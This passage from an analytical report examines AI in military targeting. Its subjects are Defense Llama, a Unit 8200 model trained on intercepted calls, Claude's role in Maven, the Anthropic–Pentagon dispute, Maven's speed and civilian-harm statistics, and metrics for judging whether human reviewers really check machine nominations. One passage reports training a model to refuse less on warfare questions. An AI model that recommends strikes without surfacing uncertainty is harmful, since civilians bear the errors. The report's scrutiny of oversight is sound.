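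Scale AI replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent the deployed product. The model gave a better answer in the company's live demonstration, reported in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). The question was which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility, with no mention of a JDAM, and the answer discussed the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. The advertisement illustrates how a loaded question can lead to bad advice, but one marketing example cannot establish how often this happens.

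Dan Tadross, who led Scale AI's work for the federal government, told DefenseScoop that ordinary language models often refused to answer questions about warfare. He said an officer whose model recommended a diplomatic solution during an exercise would "slam the laptop closed". Scale AI therefore trained Defense Llama to refuse less often. It also used intelligence agencies' style guides to train the model's tone, because an informal tone "doesn't instill a lot of confidence in its response".

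Military planners have good reason to want fewer refusals, since a tool that doesn't answer questions about weapons is of little use to them. But training a tool to refuse less could also make it less likely to advise against a strike, which is different from refusing to answer. The official style could also make readers more confident without making the answers more accurate.

### A model trained on intercepted conversations

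In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building its own language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had described it in a public lecture in 2024. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. The fullest version of the report is +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The Irish Examiner published the opening of the Guardian's account as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

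Sources said the model would help the army answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company's employees worked on the project as reservists, said officers could ask such a tool whether two people had ever met. He warned that language models often give answers that make no sense. A "yes" would be fairly easy to check if it came with a dated record, but a "no" could mean that the two never met, that nobody recorded the meeting or that the search missed it.

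Training on everyday speech could reduce some errors, such as the earlier programs' failure to distinguish whether "watermelons" in a conversation meant fruit or bombs. But a model that interprets a dialect well can still be wrong about a particular speaker.

According to +972 Magazine, Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to translate Arabic conversations into Hebrew. Commanders in the West Bank could read the translations and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres for help. This bypassed linguists who might have noticed a mistranslation. The magazine's sources worried less about accuracy than about how many arrests the tools made possible. Their testimony does not cover air strikes. The army did not answer specific questions but said that professionals led a rigorous process to ensure that intelligence was as accurate as possible.

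### Language models in US targeting software

When The Intercept reported on Defense Llama in 2024, the retired Air Force targeting officer Wes Bryant said that no US targeting unit was using such a model to choose weapons. By 2026, language models were part of Maven. According to CSIS, they let users ask plain-language questions about documents and about objects other programs had detected. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the models could also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Intentions are harder to verify than objects, because an analyst can check the label "tank" against a photograph but can't confirm from one that a convoy is preparing to attack.

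Anthropic, a US AI company, supplied Maven's language model, Claude. Reports differ on what Claude did in the war with Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven, running on Claude, suggested targets, provided coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to OODA Loop, the Post's account of Maven's role came from three people familiar with the system.

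Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. According to Vision of Humanity, Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of US targeting, because Maven was more important. These accounts may describe different parts of the same software. Maven also contains computer-vision programs and an algorithm that ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike, so evidence that Maven ranked targets does not show that Claude did.

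### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two of Anthropic's contract restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude led to a public break between them in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

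In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that it did not consider current models reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that it believed mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Publicly, both sides wanted people to remain involved in attacks, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could make this a condition of using its product.

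On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that bars its products from defence work. In August, a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views.

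A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one in September to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not how carefully people must review a list of targets.

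Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare roughly followed the usual boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company was proud to support. He said the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. Using Claude to suggest targets in Iran would therefore seem to have complied with the terms if people decided whether to attack.

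As the court describes it, the limit set no standard for how people made that decision. An officer who approved each suggestion within seconds would still have been a human making the decision. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The company's concern about reliability also applies to decision support. If a model makes too many errors to select targets alone, some of those errors will also appear in its recommendations to people. Defenders of the limit can reply that a human reviews the recommendations and can catch the errors. That is a good reason to treat the two uses differently, but only if the reviewer has enough time and evidence to catch them.

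Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier's policies can restrict a government's military choices even when its own officers formally make every decision. They propose that the state write the rules and keep the logs itself, and be able to replace any company's model. But they warn that an updated model can make different kinds of errors from the old one, and the same is presumably true of a replacement. Reviewers who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes might miss those of the next model.

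The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 2026, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that Maven had switched to other models months earlier. Vincent (2026) quotes Michael in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. These are impressions from an official who was a party to the dispute, and neither popularity nor speed measures how often a model is wrong.

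### Fluency, length and stated certainty

Civilian research suggests caution about relying on users' impressions of a language model's accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge whether a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were correct. When shown the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

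The researchers compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers. They then reworded the explanations to express more doubt when that probability was low. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated certainty can therefore help users if it reflects a real difference in reliability.

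In targeting, a small change in confidence could determine whether a reviewer approves a target. Suppose a reviewer approves nominations only when at least 80% sure. If a longer explanation raises their confidence from 75% to 85% without adding evidence, they approve a target they would otherwise have rejected.

It is uncertain how far the civilian result carries over to war. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were not deciding whether to kill anyone. A trained analyst may be more sceptical than they were and can sometimes open the original records, but may also work under greater time pressure and never learn which answers were wrong.

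The military experiments described earlier offer only indirect evidence. The West Point cadets' response to labels and the Israeli personnel's response to extra detail both fit the idea that wording and detail affect trust. But the cadets did not question a language model, so their study cannot show how a conversation with one would affect trust.

### Arguing against a strike

The same features could make a language model a better safeguard than a score. The reviewer of Samir's file could ask whether both reports came from one intercept, what the caller's exact words were, and what else "pipes" might mean. Few reviewers would have time to search all the records themselves, but a model with access to the transcript could answer in seconds, and could translate the conversation for a reviewer who doesn't know Arabic.

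An army could also have the language model look for reasons to reject each nomination before anyone approves it, so that the reviewer does not have to think of the right question. This would help only if the model produced objections to false nominations more often than to correct ones. Suppose 20 of 100 nominations are false, and the model produces objections to 15 of those and to eight of the 80 correct ones. About 65% of the nominations with an objection would be false (15 of 23), compared with about 6% of the rest (5 of 77), so the reviewer would know where to spend time. If the model produced objections to all 100, they would not help the reviewer decide which nominations to examine, and reviewers would probably start to ignore them.

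Wei and Shu propose that authorized staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting the work, see which model and data produced it, and send ambiguous cases to a higher level of review. Without these arrangements, a reviewer who received a strong objection might have no practical way to act on it.

A language model can identify reasons for doubt only in information it can retrieve or infer, so questioning it will not reveal plumbing jobs that the army never recorded.

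## Speed and scale in the US Army's experiments and the Maven Smart System

A reviewer needs time to question a nomination, whether it is a score or a paragraph written by a language model. The main argument for the US military's Maven Smart System is that it saves time. Officials have given many figures for how fast the software works and how many targets it has helped US forces strike, but far fewer for how often its nominations are correct.

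### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 with computer vision, software that picks out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, in charge. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors to describe what followed.

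Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence work more closely with combat operations. He found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The team shifted money and technology from intelligence analysis to the corps's artillery, which caused friction with the intelligence staff who had expected the funding. The people who choose what to fire at now also used software that had labelled objects for analysts.

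The name Maven refers to both a set of detection algorithms from several companies and the Maven Smart System, the platform that combines the algorithms' detections with other intelligence. According to Shabibi, Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and Palantir took its place.

The platform has since spread beyond the artillery. By March 2026, every US regional command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Croxton reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI chief said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

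### One target through the screens

Suppose a satellite takes an image of an area where the corps thinks an enemy has hidden a missile launcher. According to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article on a field artillery website, a computer-vision algorithm first searches the image for launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and Maven shows the detections to the whole staff in real time.

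In Palantir's demonstrations, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A yellow box means only that something looks like a target, such as a launcher, and a hospital gets a blue outline only if someone has entered it in the system.

A person can then move the detection forward. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated this at a Palantir conference in March 2026, beginning "Left click, right click", according to Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). Another tool proposes which aircraft or weapon to use. Maven routes the request through the chain of command for approval, then to the unit that will fire. Afterwards, analysts can store their damage assessment in the same system.

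In the corps's exercises, soldiers practise a fuller sequence in which they find possible targets, identify and locate them, remove any that are not both lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. Removing unlawful targets requires the most legal judgement, but public accounts describe it in much less detail than the clicks. These accounts do not show what evidence the approving officer sees or how many detections the staff dismiss. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, but notes that it follows the Army's existing doctrine for approving a strike.

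### What the 18th Airborne Corps measured

The corps developed its version of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that started in 2020. The exercises progress from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. In their best-known result, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. According to Probasco, many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

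The comparison suggests a very large saving in labour, but it is very rough. Probasco does not specify which measure of performance the two cells had in common. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps fired at practice targets. The two headcounts may also cover different roles, since Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff, whereas the 20 are the people in the cell itself. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers.

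Kahn and colleagues also cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. However, Probasco's study compares staff numbers, 2,000 and 20, which also differ by a factor of 100. A cell with a hundredth of the staff could take just as long over each target.

Reports of time savings cover narrower steps. C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now complete a digital "target pass" in under a minute. MeriTalk (2024) quotes the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, describing an exercise in which software identifies potential targets and staff pass them digitally to "a shooter". A pass this fast is useful when a launcher may drive away, but its duration does not measure how long people spent confirming that the target was a launcher.

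Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions among themselves, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. According to 3DTested, the head of the agency that helps run Maven said in March 2026 that the software could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. This would meet the Army's goal only if people could assess the recommendations at the same rate.

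The staffing comparison leaves out accuracy. A cell could match the 2003 cell's speed while sending twice as many wrong targets to the guns. Some accuracy data must exist, because the programme hired a company to test the software continuously. Soldiers also noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell.

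This is some of the best evidence that trained users do not follow Maven blindly. But the organizers of an exercise know where the practice targets are and can tell the soldiers what they missed, while a targeting cell in war may never learn that it chose the wrong building.

Officers involved in the exercises were also less enthusiastic than the headline result might suggest. Cogbill gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts. A small cell with fast software could therefore process many more images than a large one and still make more mistakes per image.

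### The campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was a far larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

A country that chooses when to start a war can prepare its first targets months ahead, so the first-day total doesn't show that Maven can find and check 1,000 targets in a day. The pace also seems to have slowed. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, cites a briefing by Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command that put the total at 5,500 on 11 March. That is about 460 targets a day for the first 12 days, compared with about 290 a day for the other 26. This fall would be expected if staff used up a prepared list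 and then had to find new targets, but weapons stocks, weather or a change of priorities could also explain it.

Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop, or specify which processes. The faster speed is harmless and probably helpful if software searches an archive in seconds and an officer then studies the result for an hour, but it is a serious problem if the officer also decides in seconds.

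Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force reports his claim in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A fast warning about a missile battery may save an aircrew's lives, and a false alarm will often cause only a detour. A mistaken target nomination can kill people on the ground, so the case for sending warnings quickly does not automatically apply to approving strikes.

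Officials consistently said that people remained in charge. In the March briefing, Cooper promised that people would always make the final decisions on which targets to attack, which to spare and when to fire. In April, after a pause in the fighting, he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These statements rule out a system that launches attacks by itself, but they do not specify how many people reviewed the recommendations, what share they rejected or what evidence they examined.

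Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, doubts that the reviews were adequate. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as saying that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes would follow. His description was not based on a measurement either. The Pentagon could answer the criticism more persuasively with records of how long reviews took than with another assurance that humans decide.

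The Pentagon expanded Maven before the results were available. On 9 March, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

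### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military also used Maven in a much smaller and less visible campaign in Somalia. In December 2017, it introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. For an investigation published with The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi compared US strikes in the two years before and after Maven's introduction there, using records from Airwars, an organization that monitors civilian harm. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row gives deaths per strike.

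| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

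The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. About nine of the earlier strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 32 of the later ones (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in four. Deaths per strike are also an unstable measure, because one very deadly attack can change the figure noticeably.

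A larger problem is that the United States had loosened its rules earlier in 2017. In March, President Trump signed a directive designating parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities", according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Previously, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The directive let forces kill anyone they deemed a member. Shabibi adds that the old rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

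These changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Baledogle. The count combines two countries, so it can't show exactly when the increase in Somalia began, but it shows that the administration was already escalating its air campaigns.

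The comparison also splits the period at the wrong date for testing the new rules. About nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived came after the March directive, so the "before" figures mix strict and loose rules. It would be better to compare those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived, since both came after the directive. The numbers would be small, but a change in the rules would distort them less.

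Maven and the looser rules may also have strengthened each other's effects. Detecting more possible targets makes little difference if officers must reject nearly all of them for lack of certainty. Once the rules let officers approve more strikes, each extra detection is more likely to lead to one. If they did strengthen each other, the deaths can't be neatly divided into those caused by Maven and those caused by the rules.

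The counts are also disputed. In February 2020, Airwars put civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007 at between 71 and 139, while US Africa Command acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The minimum figures in the 2026 investigation add up to 104 for just four years, so Airwars has apparently added or reclassified deaths since 2020. General Stephen Townsend, who later led Africa Command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions about Iraq and Syria were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current's article of the same title. Monitors who rely on local reports can miscount or mistake fighters for civilians. But the official total of two deaths is hard to accept without seeing how the military investigated the other reports.

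Manson reports that Maven's first generation of algorithms detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the risks of making a mistake there "weren't as high". This seems to mean the risks to the programme, since the risks to civilians were the same in Somalia as anywhere else.

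The investigation found that the Somalia record doesn't support the claim that AI made targeting more accurate or less harmful, but it didn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted response included no figures for Somalia. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare AI-assisted strikes with others in the same place under the same rules.

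Later data will not fill the gap. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but that it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### The Barisha strike

No individual death in the Somali figures can be traced to a detection by Maven. More is known about a strike on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi. According to Shabibi, US forces had focused most of their surveillance on his compound, about 300 metres away, when Maven detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost an arm, told the US broadcaster NPR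 that the three had been driving home from work at an olive press.

Computer vision is well suited to watching the surroundings while people concentrate on the main target. If the vehicle had carried fighters, detecting it might have saved American soldiers. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat.

The detection gave the commander another decision to make in the middle of a raid, without the information needed to make it, such as a closer view of the passengers or knowledge of where they had come from. A faster algorithm would not have provided that information. More surveillance of the vehicle might have, but the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound.

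The US military has not made public its evidence for rejecting Barakat's claim. Observers might have noticed the vehicle later and attacked it anyway.

### Does faster processing leave more time for judgement?

The military's case for speed is strongest where people spend most of their time on routine work. Without Maven, Probasco writes, staff collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, with many opportunities for error. Software that copies coordinates correctly could prevent a bomb from hitting the wrong house. If it also finds the relevant images in seconds, an analyst has more time to examine them. CSET argues that such tools could speed up other military planning and reduce the number of people it requires, while maintaining quality and human judgement.

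The number of targets commanders demand determines whether the time saved by software goes to judgement. Suppose 20 people work ten-hour shifts, or 200 hours a day in total. Without software, they handle 100 targets a day, spending 90 minutes gathering information on each target and 30 minutes judging it. Software then cuts the gathering to ten minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes gathering information on each | Minutes left to judge each |
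|---|---|---|
| 100, without software | 90 | 30 |
| 100, with software | 10 | 110 |
| 300, with software | 10 | 30 |
| 600, with software | 10 | 10 |

If the workload stays the same, people have almost four times as long to think about each target. If the workload triples, they have no more time than before, and if it rises sixfold, they have a third as much. An army could also use the software to cut staff. In the example, four people could handle the original 100 targets, but they would have only 14 minutes to judge each.

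The evidence suggests that the US military has used much of the time saved to handle more targets with fewer people. The corps's celebrated result was a smaller targeting cell, and the corps says it wants to make more decisions an hour. Its commander at the time, General Michael Kurilla, assessed the Maven team by targeting efficiency. In the Iran campaign, officials publicized the number of targets struck. These are natural measures for an army at war, and they do not prove that officers judged each target less carefully. But the Army has published no comparable figure showing that officers using Maven examine each target for longer or dismiss more bad ones.

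Defenders can also argue that a fast campaign spares civilians by ending the war sooner. According to the Arms Control Association, US officials say Maven's speed let forces disable Iranian weapons before Iran could rebuild its strength. Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But O'Connor reports that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Axios' sources said Cooper had told Washington in July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". A longer list might not have ended the war, and Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the pace of strikes for progress towards victory.

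Extra time also helps only if someone uses it to check the right information. Staff had years to correct the record behind the Minab school strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers rarely supply them.

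Maven could support such features. The software that finds launchers could also search for signs that a building has become a school, or alert staff when people enter a target area after an officer has approved a strike. In these uses, speed would directly protect civilians, because the warning has to arrive before the missile does. To find out whether the features worked, the military would have to investigate what its strikes hit. Lewis considers such investigations more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

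## Measuring how much of the decision the machine makes

A log entry showing that a human approved a target looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour studying the intercepted communications or clicked "approve" without reading them. Researchers who study automated advice have developed measures that can help tell these cases apart. Armies could use these measures in targeting, but each can mislead on its own, and most require information that armies rarely make public.

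### Approval rates and what review adds

The approval rate is the share of nominations that reviewers accept. A sudden change can be a sign of a problem, but the rate alone cannot show the cause. If a unit that used to approve 85% of nominations starts approving 99%, the nominations may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking them.

Suppose a list has 200 names, of which 180 are correct. A perfect reviewer rejects the 20 incorrect names and approves 90% of the list. A reviewer who rejects 20 names at random also approves 90%, but on average removes 18 correct names and only two incorrect ones, so the list is no more accurate than before. A commander who set a rejection quota to prevent rubber-stamping could get the second result.

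To calculate what review adds, an army needs the precision of the list, p, and two other rates. The error-catching rate, d, is the share of false nominations that reviewers reject, and the wrongful rejection rate, r, is the share of correct nominations that they reject. Reviewers then approve a fraction p(1 − r) of the list correctly and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − d) wrongly, so precision after review is

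p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The table applies this to 1,000 nominations with p = 0.9 and r = 0.02.

| Error-catching rate | Approved | False nominations approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 982 | 100 | 90% |
| 20% | 962 | 80 | 92% |
| 40% | 942 | 60 | 94% |
| 80% | 902 | 20 | 98% |

Review improves precision only if d is greater than r.

The same approval rate can accompany very different levels of accuracy. In the bottom row, reviewers approve 90% of nominations, and 98% of the approved targets are correct. If only 55% of the list is correct, as in the earlier example of a low threshold, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors, they again approve 90%, but only 60% of the approved targets are correct.

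Nobody has published how often human reviewers catch the errors of a deployed targeting tool. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, participants overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 40% rate carried over to targeting, review would raise precision from 90% to 94%. An average rate also wouldn't show which errors get through, since reviewers might catch most mistranslations but no outdated labels.

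### Minutes per target

Review time per target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. Eight reviewers working eight hours a day have 3,840 minutes in total. That allows about 38 minutes per target at 100 targets a day, but under four minutes at 1,000. If two people must check every target separately, each has half as long per check.

This calculation is most useful for showing that a claimed procedure is impossible. If reading a file and comparing it with a recent satellite image takes at least 15 minutes, this team can review at most 256 targets a day.

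An average can hide very uneven work. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 targets, the time B. reportedly spent on each of Lavender's nominations, and 35 minutes on each of the other 100, they also average just under four minutes. The median, 20 seconds, would reveal the difference.

Time pressure could also lower the error-catching rate. Suppose the eight reviewers catch 80% of false nominations at 100 targets a day but only 20% at 1,000. If 90% of each list is correct, the reviewers approve two false nominations a day at the slower pace and 80 at the faster one, so a tenfold increase in nominations leads to a 40-fold increase in false approvals.

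The evidence on time pressure is less clear than this example suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

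### Selection before review

Approval rates and review times cover only the candidates who reach a human reviewer. Suppose software screens 10,000 candidates and recommends 200, and the reviewer rejects 20 of those. The reviewer has judged 2% of the candidates. Of the 9,820 who are not approved, the software excluded 9,800 and the reviewer excluded 20.

The share of candidates that people judge reflects how much the software influences whom they consider. But it depends heavily on whom the army counts as a candidate. If the army counts everyone in a city, the share becomes tiny, although a human analyst would never have considered most of those people either. People also choose the threshold that determines how long the list is. The share is more useful for comparing the same unit over time than for comparing different armies.

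Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a more general measure based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty about an outcome. If X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's output, the human share is

H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision and H(X|Y) is what remains once the machine's output is known. A share of 0 means that the output completely determines the decision, and a share of 1 means that the two are unrelated.

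For the 10,000 candidates, H(X) is about 0.130 bits. The machine's output removes all uncertainty about the people it left out, so uncertainty remains only about the 200 on the list. This remaining uncertainty averages about 0.009 bits across all candidates, which makes the human share about 7%. An army could also truthfully report a human share of 100% by calculating it for the list alone. Everyone on the list has the same machine output, "nominated", so that output cannot explain why the reviewer approved some and rejected others.

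Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a model of a weapon whose operator always has the final say. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the human share fell below 20%. This assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is, uses its output rationally and values each outcome as the machine's designers do.

A larger human share is not necessarily better. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%, while one who investigates thoroughly and usually agrees with an accurate machine has a low share. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was better at it, so their share was higher than it should have been.

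### Weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their own estimate towards the machine's:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a reviewer first thinks there is a 30% chance that Samir supplies rockets, sees a machine estimate of 90% and settles on 60%, the weight given to the machine's advice is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if the reviewer adopts it completely.

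Weight of advice can separate persuasion from prior agreement. A reviewer's final estimate may be close to the machine's because seeing the machine's estimate changed their mind or because they had already reached a similar figure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses the measure for this reason.

The formula becomes unreliable when the reviewer's first estimate is close to the advice. If the reviewer starts at 88%, sees advice of 90% and moves to 94%, the weight is 3. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. Researchers often change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true size of the effect.

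A high weight may also be justified. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight of 0.8 means that someone treats the machine's estimate as four times as informative as their own (0.8 / 0.2). Whether that is too much depends on how good the two estimates are. Rosbach and colleagues cite research which found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, although 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

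### Rightly following and rightly rejecting advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates that take account of whether the advice was correct. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong.

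These rates show differences that simpler measures, such as the switch fraction, miss. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. In the invented example below, two teams each disagree with a machine 50 times and have the same switch fraction, but only one benefits from the advice.

| | Team A | Team B |
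|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 36 of 50 (72%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 24 of 30 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
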